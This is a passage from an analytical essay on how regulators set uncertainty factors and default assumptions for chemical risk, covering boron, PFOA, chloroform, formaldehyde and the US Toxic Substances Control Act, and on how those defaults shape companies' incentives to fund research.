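EPA could not rely on measurements of boron itself to account for differences among people. The study of pregnant women had only 16 subjects and did not control what they ate. The results varied so much that a lower bound three standard deviations below the average would have been negative. The agency instead used the glomerular filtration rate, the speed at which the kidneys filter blood, which doctors had measured much more carefully. Across three studies of healthy pregnant women, this rate averaged 161.5 millilitres a minute, and the lower bounds averaged 85.8. For each study, EPA divided the average rate by the lower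 bound. The mean of the three ratios was 1.93, which EPA rounded up to 2.0.

Using two standard deviations, as earlier analysts had, instead of three would have given a factor of about 1.5 on the same three studies. EPA was concerned about preeclampsia, a complication that affects 3 to 5% of pregnant women and can impair their kidneys. In one of the studies, a bound two standard deviations below the healthy average was slightly above the average for women with preeclampsia, so it would have failed to cover about half of them.

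Nobody had useful data on dynamics, so both of those defaults stayed. EPA had divided each factor of ten evenly, so each default was 3.16:

3.3 × 3.16 × 2.0 × 3.16 = 66

Dividing 10.3 by 66 gives 0.156 milligrams per kilogram a day, which EPA rounded to 0.2. The default of 100 would have given 0.103, or 0.1 after rounding. The data justified an increase of about 50 percent, but rounding doubled the figure instead. For a woman who weighs 60 kilograms, the daily amount went from 6 milligrams to 12.

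The borax producer U.S. Borax supplied some of this evidence. According to EPA's *IRIS Toxicological Review of Boron and Compounds (External Review Draft 2001)* (2001), the agency received new kinetic data from the company after putting its assessment through internal and external review. It then rewrote the relevant sections and used the data to derive a new factor. Toxicologists had said in 1998 that more kinetic studies in rats would give a stronger basis for replacing the default, so the company, which had a stake in the limit, appears to have seen which data were missing and provided them.

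But the company's data affected the total less than this history suggests. The table shows what the total would have been with different combinations of evidence.

| Evidence used | Total factor | Dose before rounding (mg/kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.103 |
| Boron clearance in rats and women | 104 | 0.099 |
| Kidney filtration in healthy pregnant women | 63 | 0.163 |
| Both, as in EPA's assessment | 66 | 0.156 |
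| Both, with WHO's split of 4.0 and 2.5 between species | 52 | 0.198 |

The clearance studies from 2000 and 2001 replaced a default of 3.16 with 3.3, which by itself would have made the limit slightly stricter. The whole reduction came from kidney measurements that doctors had published between 1981 and 1996 for medical reasons. EPA may still have abandoned the default of 100 because of U.S. Borax's data, which ruled out a much larger difference between rats and women. Under WHO's split, the same clearance studies would have replaced 4.0 instead of 3.16 and reduced the total. How much a company gains from a study thus depends partly on how the agency had already divided the factor of ten.

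The size of the factor also depends on who interprets the data. Zhao, Unrine and Dourson (1999) compared two WHO groups that had assessed boron in the 1990s. The groups had much the same data but interpreted it so differently that one used a total factor of about 25 and the other used 60.

Once EPA had changed the dose, other parties could benefit. EPA's *Health Effects Support Document for Boron* (2014) reproduced the 2004 assessment for officials deciding whether to regulate boron in drinking water. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, also reviewed the evidence on boron in work on coal ash and drinking water, and recommended more research to reduce the uncertainty in the dose. A power company with boron in its ash would gain from a looser limit whether or not it had paid for any of the studies, so each company has less reason to pay.

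### What regulators have adopted

Boron is a favourable case, and the broader record is thinner. Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of chemical-specific adjustment factors (CSAF) based on recent international experience*, reviewed experience with CSAFs since WHO published its manual. They searched databases of published research, using more search terms than WHO's own because researchers used so many names for the same thing. In 2015 they also wrote to about 60 institutions in a WHO network and, through the OECD, to about 70 government bodies, industry associations and other interested parties. Only eight organisations replied formally, and six of those mentioned failed attempts to develop or adopt a CSAF but no successful ones.

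The search found more than 100 actual or potential CSAFs, with some overlap, and 34 of them came from regulators. Regulators derived about half of the 34 by comparing measured values, as EPA did with boron. For the other half, they used a physiologically based kinetic model, which simulates how a chemical moves through the organs. The model converts the dose in animals into the human dose that would produce the same internal exposure, so the assessor needs no further factor for kinetic differences between species.

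Regulators had replaced some parts of the factor of 100 far more often than others. Most of their CSAFs concerned kinetic differences between animals and people. For kinetic differences among people, Bhat and colleagues found only one explicit regulatory factor calculated as a ratio, the 2.0 for boron, although regulators had also used models or partial data for methylmercury and trichloroethylene. They found no regulatory factor at all for dynamic differences among people. Evidence can in theory replace that default of 3.16 as easily as the others, but companies had little reason to study those differences, just as they had little reason to study the low-dose risks of a food additive that the FDA had to refuse.

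Research on dynamic differences between species can greatly reduce the total safety factor. The solvent 2-butoxyethanol destroys red blood cells, but human cells are much more resistant to it than rat cells. Based on laboratory tests on these cells, Health Canada replaced the default of 2.5 with 0.1. This reduced the total by a factor of 25, far more than all the work on boron did.

Regulators also rejected some proposals. Japan's Food Safety Commission considered a CSAF for boron but kept the default, partly because the kinetic data did not come from Asian populations. In a draft assessment of bromate in drinking water, Health Canada kept the tenfold factor between species because there were no human data to check the model against. EPA rejected a kinetic model for the solvent N-methyl-2-pyrrolidone in a 2012 draft, but used it in 2015 after the agency and the model's developers had improved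 it together. This suggests that a refusal can lead to better evidence if the regulator explains what is wrong and is willing to look again.

Bhat and colleagues noticed that regulators tended to use defaults when the data would have loosened a limit, as Health Canada did when it set a drinking-water limit for chloroform. Several of the organisations that replied said public health agencies need to be cautious. Bhat and colleagues consider this a misunderstanding, because a factor calculated from data on the chemical is less uncertain than a default. That is a good argument about accuracy, but an official who expects more blame for a limit that is too loose than for one that is too strict may still prefer the default. A company that foresees this has less reason to pay for a study.

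Some companies got smaller factors without studying their own chemicals. For carbofuran and several other pesticides whose harm depends on peak concentration, experts on pesticide residues have replaced each kinetic default with a factor of two. They relied on data from 75 drugs showing that peaks vary less than the area under the curve. EPA's 2014 guidance on data-derived extrapolation factors also covers factors for groups of chemicals with shared properties, not just single chemicals. These approaches use existing knowledge well, but a manufacturer that has already received part of the reduction without testing has less to gain from measuring its own product.

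### Data that raise the factor

PFOA and PFOS are fluorine compounds that manufacturers used in non-stick and stain-resistant products. People eliminate them much more slowly than laboratory animals do. In 2016 EPA used kinetic models to convert animal doices into equivalent human doses. Bhat and colleagues calculated that these conversions corresponded to factors of 189 for PFOA and 196 for PFOS, compared with the default of 4.0 for kinetic differences between species. If EPA had used the default and changed nothing else, the permitted doses would have been 47 and 49 times as high.

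Regulators took some time to accept this. In 2008 the European Food Safety Authority applied the usual factor of 100 to PFOA and added a factor of only two for uncertainty about its kinetics. A year later, EPA used a much larger factor in a provisional assessment, based on how long the chemical stays in the body. British advisers adopted the European value because they thought EPA's method needed too many unsupported assumptions. Their doubts about the data may well have been reasonable, but a demanding standard of proof protects the public only when the default errs on the safe side, and the default they fell back on was far too small.

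The possibility of such a result may also discourage testing. A firm might earn 10 million under the default and 12 million if a kinetic study costing 1 million doubled the permitted dose. If the firm is sure of a good result, the study is worth doing. But suppose there is a one in ten chance that the chemical behaves like PFOA, in which case the firm must report the result and loses the whole 10 million. The expected gain before the cost of the study is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 million, which is less than the study costs, so the firm does not run it.

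A regulator could deal with this by making the default depend on the kind of chemical. Bhat and colleagues say that toxicologists can now often anticipate, from a chemical's structure or class, whether people will clear it much more slowly than animals. If the kinetic default for such chemicals were 200 instead of 4.0, a manufacturer with a harmless one would have a strong reason to measure how fast people excrete it, and the manufacturer of a chemical like PFOA would gain nothing by not measuring it.

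### Whether tenfold factors are cautious

Most of the kinetic and dynamic factors that Bhat and colleagues collected were lower than the defaults, which they take as a sign that the defaults are cautious. The chemicals are not a random sample, however. A company has more reason to pay for a study when it expects a low factor, so published factors would tend to be low even if the defaults were about right on average. But regulators were reluctant to adopt low factors, which would make the adopted ones look higher. It is hard to say how far these two biases offset each other.

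Martin and colleagues reach a different view by considering the factors' original purpose. The international committee that endorsed a factor of 100 in 1957 intended it to cover, among other things, the possibility that food additives make one another more harmful. By the early 1980s, regulators had dropped this aim but kept the number. Renwick's early analysis tentatively suggested total factors from 1.2 to 7,500, depending on the case, so a default of 100 would be more than enough in some cases and far too small in others.

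The starting dose may also be less safe than it looks, because a small experiment can easily miss a harmful effect. Martin and colleagues report that the supposed no-effect dose has in some cases been associated with effects as large as 25%. A company that uses fewer animals is therefore more likely to get a high "no-effect" dose and a loose limit. The statistical lower bound that EPA used for boron corrects this incentive, because a larger and better experiment usually reduces the uncertainty and raises the bound.

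Varshavsky, Rayasam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered* that a factor of ten is too small to cover the differences among people. They note that exposure before birth, existing illness, poverty and exposure to several chemicals at once can each make a person more vulnerable. They recommend larger defaults for human variability and separate factors for stage of life and for combined exposures.

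The case for a larger default is strongest for people whom kinetic studies leave out, because a few healthy adult volunteers can reveal very little about newborns or people who already carry high levels of other pollutants. A larger default would also give companies more reason to replace it with data, but only for the parts they can study. A manufacturer can measure how quickly pregnant women excrete its product, but it can hardly show that poverty makes no difference to the harm. A factor for poverty would therefore protect people without prompting much research from the firm.

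### Which chemicals get studied

According to WHO's manual, the amount of data on a substance often depends on its economic importance. Where people's exposure is very far below the dose that harms animals, WHO advises that more sophisticated data would not be worth the experiments on animals and people. That is sensible, because a default that doesn't restrict anybody costs little. But it also means that a company will pay for a kinetic study only if the default limits its sales and those sales are large enough to cover the study's cost.

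That group can be small, as it was for boron. According to EPA, people typically get 0.5 to 3.1 milligrams of boron a day from food, well below the 6 milligrams that the default factor of 100 would have allowed a 60-kilogram woman. The looser limit therefore made no difference to most people's diets and mattered mainly to those with an interest in larger exposures, for example through drinking water.

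The number of CSAFs is a poor measure of how much research the defaults have caused. Bhat and colleagues recorded the chemical, the agency, the type of factor and the method, but they did not sort the data by who had paid for them or why. Some of the 34 regulatory factors rest on research that would have existed anyway, such as the kidney studies behind boron's 2.0. The 34 also include factors for methylmercury and cadmium as food contaminants. No firm stands to profit from a smaller factor for mercury in fish the way U.S. Borax might from a smaller one for boron, so public bodies need their own reasons to fund that work.

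The count could also be too low, because a company that dislikes a limit can pay for a better animal study instead of challenging the uncertainty factor. Such a study never appears in a list of CSAFs, even if the default is what made it worth paying for. EPA's earlier limit for boron, 0.09 milligrams per kilogram a day, came from experiments with only four dogs of each sex at each dose, and three of the four untreated male dogs examined also had damaged testes. When EPA switched to the larger rat studies, the starting dose rose from 8.8 to 10.3 milligrams per kilogram a day, an increase of 17% before any change to the factor of 100.

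Even so, 34 regulatory factors worldwide is a small number for a method that can require as few as five volunteers. The cost of the measurements is unlikely to be the main obstacle. WHO expected suitable data to be rare, partly because the standard tests that regulators require do not produce them. Bhat and colleagues suggest redesigning those tests to reveal more about how a chemical causes harm. If companies had to collect kinetic data routinely, they could no longer avoid unfavorable results by not taking the measurements.

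## Chloroform and the strength of evidence needed to depart from a default

Companies can collect plenty of data and still face a default, because a regulator has to decide that the data are strong enough to replace it. The EPA hesitated to replace its default for chloroform even after it had accepted the science. Chloroform forms in tap water when the chlorine used to kill germs reacts with natural material. In March 1998 the EPA announced that small amounts of chloroform probably carry no risk of cancer, but nine months later it set a drinking water goal that assumed they do.

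### A straight line or a threshold

An experiment on a few hundred rats cannot detect a cancer risk of one in 100,000. The EPA therefore measures tumours at high doses and, by default, draws a straight line from there down to zero, which implies that any dose above zero carries some risk. This assumption makes most sense for chemicals that damage DNA directly, since one altered cell could in principle start a tumour.

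The EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform in 1994 because male rats that drank it had developed kidney tumours, more of them at higher doses, and nobody yet knew enough about how it caused them (EPA, 1998). Over the next few years researchers published more than 30 further toxicology studies, which suggested that chloroform did not cause tumours by damaging DNA directly. Large doses kill cells in the liver and kidneys, and the surviving cells divide quickly to replace them. Each division can introduce a copying error, so cancer can develop if cells keep dying and regrowing for a long time, but a dose too small to kill cells does not start this process.

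In 1997 a panel of ten scientists co-sponsored by the EPA concluded that chloroform was likely to cause cancer in people above a certain range of doses and unlikely to do so below it. Much of the laboratory work came from the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, which chemical companies jointly funded. A shared laboratory is one way to avoid the problem that arose with boron, where each company would rather let another pay for the studies.

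### From 300 parts per billion back to zero

Under the US Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA first sets a health goal at a level that causes no known or anticipated harm and leaves an adequate margin of safety. It then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as feasible. In March 1998 the EPA agreed with the panel and calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion from the cancer evidence, using a 1,000-fold margin. It proposed 300 parts per billion instead, because lower doses can injure the liver.

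The final rule in December went back to a goal of zero. EPA still called the science behind the threshold "well founded", but it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board and the affected groups before giving up its long-held policy of zero goals for carcinogens, and Congress had set a deadline of November 1998. Some critics had argued that the evidence on DNA damage was mixed and that chloroform reaches the tap along with other chemicals that do cause mutations. Others complained about the process, because EPA had changed the assumptions on which several groups had negotiated the wider rule. EPA rejected the scientific objections but thought the complaints about the process deserved more discussion. It also pointed out that the choice of goal would not affect water companies, because the enforceable limit of 80 parts per billion for chloroform and three related chemicals combined would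 be the same either way.

According to Water Online (1998), the Chlorine Chemistry Council, a trade association, accused the EPA of ignoring 20 years of peer-reviewed research. Its members also had money at stake, because the law on contaminated sites can require companies to clean up water to the drinking-water goal. At the Stringfellow waste site, the EPA had already set a chloroform target of 6 parts per billion, the level at which cancer risk is one in a million if dose and risk have a straight-line relationship. That target is a hundredth of the 600 parts per billion that the EPA later calculated by assuming a threshold for the same kind of harm.

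### What the court held

The council sued and won. The EPA had set a goal of zero even though it had concluded that chloroform has a threshold. In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), published in Environmental Law Reporter, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that this goal violated the Act's requirement to use the best available peer-reviewed science.

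The judges did not accept that the EPA could wait for its advisers. New evidence might always contradict current evidence, so an agency that could wait for it would never have to act on what it knows. The EPA also said it was reconsidering how much of people's chloroform exposure comes from drinking water, which left the right goal between 70 and 300 parts per billion. The court replied that this might justify choosing 70, but not zero. The EPA also argued that its March findings were not its "ultimate conclusions" and that the zero goal was only an interim decision, which the judges called "semantic somersaults".

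By then the EPA had stopped defending the rule. Its advisers' draft report, which supported a threshold, came out on the day of the oral argument. The agency offered to withdraw the zero goal, but it did not promise a different one, and the judges ruled anyway.

The decision is narrow. The council accepted the straight line as a valid default, and it won because the EPA had already found the evidence sufficient. Under the agency's own draft guidelines, the default drops out when adequate data show that a straight line is "not the most reasonable working judgment". The same court had earlier upheld a zero goal for the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene in *International Fabricare Inst. v. EPA*, and it later found that the EPA had used the best available science for its limits on radioactive substances in water (D.C. Circuit, 2003). A company that has not convinced the agency therefore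 gains little from the chloroform ruling. The ruling may also make agencies slower to admit that they are convinced, since officials who must act on a published conclusion have a reason to word it more guardedly.

### What replaced the zero

The agency deleted the goal in May 2000, in EPA's *Removal of the Maximum Contaminant Level Goal for Chloroform* (2000), and put nothing in its place. A new figure, 70 parts per billion, came only with EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations Stage 2 Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts Rule* (2006). For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two litres a day, the calculation is:

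0.01 mg/kg a day × 70 kg ÷ 2 litres × 0.20 = 0.07 mg per litre

The 0.01 is a daily dose meant to protect the liver. EPA's *Chloroform* derives it by dividing a dose of 1.0 from animal data by a total uncertainty factor of 100. The 0.20 is the share of a person's total chloroform that the EPA allots to drinking water, with the rest left for other sources. In March 1998 the agency had used 0.80, which gives a goal of 0.28, or roughly the 300 parts per billion it proposed then. The lower share is itself a default, which the EPA had long used for most drinking-water contaminants when it was unsure about exposure. The agency therefore gave up the straight line but kept two other cautious allowances, the uncertainty factor and the 0.20 share, and using 0.20 instead of 0.80 cut the goal by three-quarters. A company that wanted a higher goal would next have had to study how much chloroform people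 absorb in showers and swimming pools.

The zero goal lasted only two years after the EPA accepted the evidence against it, but a company that needed a definite figure for planning had to wait nearly eight. At an interest rate of 7%, a gain that arrives eight years late loses about two-fifths of its value. Delay can therefore discourage research even if the regulator eventually accepts the result.

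The EPA also did not apply the chloroform evidence to related chemicals. Bromodichloromethane, another of the four chemicals under the joint limit, kept its goal of zero because nobody had established how it causes tumours. Trichloroacetic acid is a by-product that causes liver tumours in mice but not in rats. The EPA calculated its goal from the dose that harms the liver, as with chloroform, then divided by a further ten because the chemical might cause cancer, giving 20 parts per billion. A factor of ten encourages research better than a goal of zero, because a regulator can reduce it in steps as evidence comes in, even when a study falls short of proof.

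*Chloroform carcinogenicity*, a 2022 EPA conference abstract, reports that agency scientists reassessing inhaled chloroform were asking whether newer studies should change the conclusion that it has a threshold. They had found fewer than ten new studies on damage to genes, and only three that dealt with mutations specifically.

### Health Canada's two assessments

Health Canada had good data on chloroform too, and in 2001 it used them in a kinetic model to assess the chemical under Canada's environmental protection law. But when it set a drinking-water limit in 2006, it kept the default factor of 4.0 for kinetic differences between species instead of using the model. Bhat and colleagues calculated that the model corresponded to a factor of 0.44. Using that factor, with nothing else changed, would have made the limit about nine times as high.

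Health Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* gives that as part of the explanation. Using the model would have raised the limit considerably, the effects of these chemicals on people were uncertain, and chloroform was being used to represent all trihalomethanes. The last point is a good one, because evidence about chloroform in the liver does not settle whether the group causes cancer elsewhere in the body. The EPA's 2006 rule describes a pooled analysis of six studies in which men had a higher risk of bladder cancer when their water contained more than 50 parts per billion of trihalomethanes. The EPA did not think the studies proved that chlorinated water causes cancer, but better knowledge of how chloroform behaves in the liver could not rule it out.

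The size of the change is a worse reason to demand stronger evidence, because it has no bearing on whether the model is right. If officials grow more reluctant as the correction gets larger, companies become less likely to succeed when they have more to gain, and the defaults furthest from the truth become the hardest to displace. The EPA avoided this by loosening the goal for chloroform, the chemical the evidence concerned, and leaving the enforceable limit on the trihalomethane mixture unchanged. Canada's limit of 100 parts per billion for the group was still in force when Health Canada published its *Draft Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality, Trihalomethanes*, on which consultation closed in April 2025.

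### How much proof to ask for

The court never had to decide how strong evidence must be before the EPA accepts it. The National Academies committee had tried to answer that question in 1994, but its members could not agree. As far as the committee could tell, the EPA dropped a default when knowledgeable scientists agreed that the evidence justified doing so, but the agency had never clearly said what kind of evidence it required.

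Finkel's "plausible conservatism" test requires consensus on a cautious replacement for the default. Showing that a chemical like chloroform probably has a threshold would not meet this test. The straight line is more cautious than a threshold, so it stays as long as scientists find it plausible. To adopt a replacement more cautious than the default, scientists need only agree that the replacement is plausible.

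McClellan and North thought scientists should weigh the alternatives case by case. They wrote in the National Academies report that if both models were plausible, the assessor should give the official both risk estimates, and the official could then openly override a cautious assumption as a matter of policy. McClellan was then running the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, so he knew what persuades companies to pay for research, but he also had an interest in the answer.

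Finkel's test is strict, but evidence can meet it. Unleaded gasoline and several other chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats, but not in females or in other species. Researchers traced the tumours to a protein that male rats, unlike people, make in large amounts, and in 1991 the EPA agreed to disregard these tumours. Finkel thought this evidence would probably have passed his test. But another scientist soon suggested that the protein might merely carry poisons to the kidney, in which case some human protein could do the same.

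Something similar happened with the solvent methylene chloride, for which the EPA cut its risk estimate to about a ninth of its earlier value after studies of how different species break the solvent down. Portier and Kaplan then calculated that the agency should have raised the estimate instead if it had allowed for the uncertainty in the new model. Cases like these support Finkel's claim that a theory most scientists accept is less likely to be overturned a few years later. But Finkel also admitted in the National Academies appendix that asking for consensus slows the adoption of less cautious models.

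The choice of default can affect what kind of research companies do, as well as how much. The EPA normally relied on whichever group of test animals was most sensitive. Finkel pointed out that if the agency averaged all the groups instead, companies would benefit from running more routine animal tests, which could dilute a bad result. Under the existing default, companies had to find out which animals resemble people, which is harder and much more useful.

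The EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines reversed the earlier order, so assessors now start by analysing all the data on a chemical and use a default only where the data leave a gap. For risks at low doses, the straight line still applies unless there are sufficient data to establish a mechanism that works differently. People can disagree about what is sufficient, so the change is less of a victory for McClellan and North than it sounds.

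A later National Academies committee, which again included Finkel, wanted a clearer rule. Its report, *Science and Decisions* (2009), proposed that the EPA adopt an alternative when it is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible than the default. The alternative no longer has to be cautious, but being slightly more plausible is not enough. The committee also argued that a population may have no risk-free dose even if each person has a threshold. People differ in how much damage they can withstand, and some already have diseased livers or kidneys, so a small extra dose might push a few of them past their thresholds.

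### What each standard is worth to a firm

Suppose that a group of companies could spend 2 million on research into whether its chemical has a threshold, and that replacing the default would be worth 10 million. The companies see a 10% chance that the results will leave scientists 97% sure of a threshold, a 25% chance that scientists will be 88% sure, and a 25% chance that they will be 65% sure. Otherwise the results won't favour a threshold. Finkel's test might accept only the strongest of these results, and the "clearly superior" test might accept the two strongest. A rule of always using the likelier model would accept all three.

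| Standard | Chance of replacing the default | Expected gain after costs (millions) | Chance that a replaced default was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible conservatism | 10% | −1 | 3% |
| Clearly superior | 35% | 1.5 | 9% |
| Likelier model | 60% | 4 | 20% |

These numbers are invented, and none of the people who proposed the standards put percentages on them, but the numbers illustrate what the two sides were worried about. Under Finkel's test, companies don't do the research, so a default that is quite possibly wrong stays in place and nobody learns anything new. Under the loosest rule, companies readily do the research, but one in five of the defaults they displace was correct, and replacing those leaves the public with too little protection.

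The research is worth paying for only if replacing the default is worth more than 20 million under Finkel's test, or more than about 5.7 million under "clearly superior". The table has no row for the 2005 guidelines because so much depends on the official. If the companies think they are equally likely to get an official who applies Finkel's test or one who prefers the more likely model, their chance of success is 35%, the same as under "clearly superior". But they can't tell in advance how much evidence to collect, so they may stop too early or pay for studies they don't need.

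### Whether the law allows a pessimistic default

An agency also needs legal authority to make cautious assumptions. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), the D.C. Circuit considered an official opinion on how much lobster fishing endangers the North Atlantic right whale, which can die when tangled in fishing lines. Where the data were uncertain, the Service had used pessimistic assumptions to give the whale the benefit of the doubt. The Service based this approach on a remark in a 1979 congressional report.

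The court held that the Endangered Species Act did not authorize this. The Act requires agencies to use the best available data to judge whether harm is likely, and the judges took that to mean predicting likely outcomes, not worst cases. If the Service lacked a clear and substantial basis for predicting an effect, it had to leave the effect out.

The ruling doesn't threaten every default margin. The Safe Drinking Water Act explicitly requires an adequate margin of safety, so the EPA has firmer legal ground for caution about tap water than the Service had for whales. Where a statute has no such wording, the ruling reverses the incentive to gather evidence. If an agency must ignore harm that it cannot show, the fishing industry does better when nobody knows how many whales its lines kill, so it has no reason to pay to find out.

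### Formaldehyde in 2025

McClellan and North used formaldehyde to show how research can bring a risk estimate down. The research gave grounds for doubting that risk falls in a straight line with dose. In the main rat experiment, many animals that breathed 14.3 parts per million developed nasal cancer. According to the National Academies, a straight line from that result predicted 37 tumours at 5.6 parts per million and 15 at 2 parts per million. The researchers found two tumours at 5.6 parts per million and none at 2.

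But the EPA never made the lower estimates official. When it completed a new assessment in August 2024, it based its straight-line estimate on cancers among factory workers instead of rats. The new estimate of cancer risk at one part per million is about 0.013, close to the 0.016 the agency calculated in 1987. In January 2025 the EPA relied on the new assessment when it found that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk. In December, under a new administration, it proposed to abandon the straight line and treat a concentration low enough to prevent irritation of the eyes and airways as low enough to prevent cancer too.

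The proposal may be right about the biology, since the rat results look more like a threshold than a straight line. It is less encouraging as an example of evidence displacing a default, because the studies were largely the same in December as in January and officials mainly changed how they weighed them. A company that expects the standard of proof to change with elections has less reason to pay for a ten-year research programme, and more reason to save its existing studies for a friendlier administration or spend the money on lobbying.

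## Untested chemicals under the US Toxic Substances Control Act and California's Proposition 65

Most industrial chemicals have been studied far less than chloroform and formaldehyde, and whether anyone tests them depends partly on how the law treats them while data are missing. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) as enacted in 1976, a lack of data protected manufacturers, because a chemical could usually stay on the market until the EPA justified a restriction. California's Proposition 65 instead requires a business to warn people it exposes to a listed chemical unless it can prove that the risk is insignificant, so a lack of data counts against the business.

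### What TSCA asked of manufacturers

TSCA covers industrial chemicals such as solvents and the ingredients of paints and plastics. Other laws cover pesticides, drugs and food additives. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them. A company with a new chemical had to notify the agency at least 90 days before making it and describe the chemical, its planned uses and the likely exposures. The company also had to submit any test results it already had, but it didn't have to test the chemical before giving notice.

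According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, the EPA estimated that most of the notices companies filed for new chemicals contained no test data of any kind and that only about 15% contained health or safety data. The Environmental Defense Fund gives similar figures: 67% of notices had no test data, 85% had no health data, and more than 95% had no data on harm to wildlife and ecosystems. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a set of them could take more than a year.

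The EPA filled the gap by comparing each new molecule with similar ones that had already been tested. Officials told GAO that the computer models they used for this were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger. When PPG Industries, a manufacturer, checked the models against test data on polymers in 2001, they were highly accurate for rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for algae growth. Only about 20% of notices went on to a detailed review, and for the rest the EPA usually went no further than the prediction. A company therefore had a reason to test its molecule only if it resembled a known poison.

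Before the EPA could require tests of a chemical already on the market, it had to find, based on evidence, that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. It then had to write a regulation, which often took years. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals. Under a programme that started in 1998, companies began to volunteer data on about 2,800 chemicals sold in large amounts, but the industry had not agreed to test 300 others that the EPA originally wanted to include.

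### Why it could pay not to know

In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) argues that rules like these rewarded companies for staying ignorant. Wagner calls the testing provision a "Catch 22" because a manufacturer could fight a demand for tests by pointing out that the EPA had too little evidence of harm, even though the EPA wanted the tests because it lacked that evidence. About 80% of the 45,000 products on the market before 1984 had no toxicity data. Makers of new pesticides, by contrast, must work through an EPA list of more than 100 core studies before selling them.

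Restricting a chemical took even more evidence than ordering tests. The EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable and that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down the agency's ban on asbestos, a proven carcinogen. GAO pointed out that the European Union and many other countries have largely banned it. In 1994 GAO found that the agency had issued rules on only nine chemicals in almost 18 years. Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026) count more narrowly in *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished* and find one final, enforceable rule in the first 40 years.

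One of Wagner's best examples comes from a different law, which requires factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. The EPA listed a chemical called DMP based on two Soviet studies from the 1960s, the only ones available. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit rejected the listing because the studies were poorly documented. Companies that released DMP avoided having to report it partly because nobody, including them, had done better research.

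The inequality for a firm deciding whether to test shows how bad these incentives were. An unrestricted chemical already has the loosest possible default, so V(g) equals V(d) and the expected gain from a good result is zero, however likely that result is. Only the possible loss from a bad result and the price of the test remain, so on regulatory grounds alone the firm would refuse even a free test.

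TSCA also required companies to report immediately any information suggesting that a chemical posed a substantial risk. Congress was responding to cases like vinyl chloride, which gave factory workers a rare liver cancer. Manufacturers had been slow to disclose its dangers. Wagner thinks this kind of duty makes ignorance even more attractive, because a company that looks for risks has to report any it finds.

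The duty to report matters most for tests that a company might run for its own reasons, such as protecting its workers or heading off lawsuits. Suppose such a test costs $1 million and is worth $2 million to the company. Suppose also that it has a one in five chance of a bad result, and that the resulting restrictions would cost the company $6 million. If the company may keep the result to itself, it gains $1 million by testing. If it must report the result and the EPA always acts on reports, it loses an expected $0.2 million by testing (2 − 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.2), so it doesn't run the test.

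But the EPA seldom managed to act under the original TSCA, which weakens this part of Wagner's argument. If only one bad report in ten led to restrictions, the expected loss would fall from 1.2 million to 0.12 million, and the company would test. The agency could hardly restrict even asbestos, so companies that reported a problem may have had more to fear from lawsuits and worried customers. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, companies have also submitted more than 20,000 substantial-risk reports since 1977, covering test results as well as deaths and injuries among workers. These reports don't refute Wagner, because nobody can count the tests that companies decided not to run, but they do show that ignorance was far from universal.

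### What Congress changed in 2016

Since Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016, the EPA has had to make a formal finding on the safety of every new chemical before anyone may manufacture it. Previously, a company could go ahead after 90 days if the agency raised no objection, and the agency made determinations on only around 20% of submissions, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

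The amendments also changed how the EPA treats missing data. Under the old law, the EPA could restrict a new chemical for lack of information only if it could also show a possible unreasonable risk, or large-scale production with substantial exposure. According to Marrapese and colleagues, it can now do so for lack of information alone. For chemicals already on the market, the agency can order tests without first writing a regulation. It judges the risk without considering costs, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy.

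Restrictions became much more common. The EPA reports that since 2016 it has regulated 1,087 new chemicals and prohibited 23, and that companies have withdrawn another 491. Together these make up about two-thirds of all notices for new chemicals. The EPA has also completed rules on ten existing chemicals.

It is less clear that companies now do more testing. The law still sets no minimum package of data, as Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* points out. The EPA seldom bans a new chemical outright and usually lets the company proceed under an order that sets conditions on making and using it. A company that accepts the conditions needn't test. The withdrawals are as hard to interpret as those in the EU's pesticide review, because the count doesn't include the companies' reasons.

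Delay may have become a bigger burden than the conditions. In February 2023 GAO reported that the EPA typically finished its review within the legal 90 days less than 10% of the time. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade group, counted 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 were past the deadline and 307 had been waiting more than a year. If every applicant waits, including those with excellent data, the wait burdens new chemicals regardless of the evidence for them. As with chloroform, delay reduces the value of a good result. It also favours older chemicals that are already on sale and may be no better understood.

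Congress may reverse part of the change. A draft bill that the House of Representatives released in January 2026 would require the EPA to find that an unreasonable risk is "more likely than not" to occur. The agency could hardly show that for an untested chemical, so missing data would probably help manufacturers again.

### Assumptions about drums and dust

A toxic chemical does little damage if nobody comes into contact with it, so the EPA also estimates how much of each new chemical will escape into the environment and how much workers will breathe in or get on their skin. These estimates depend on details such as how much residue stays in a tank before cleaning. If the company doesn't provide a figure, or doesn't support it with evidence, the agency uses a standard assumption.

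On 24 November 2025, EPA (2025) published a summary of these default values and invited industry to send representative data that might improve them. AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) describes the summary's two tables, one for releases to the environment and one for workers' exposure. The values came from EPA's existing models and from published scenarios for particular industries, which an experienced applicant could already look up.

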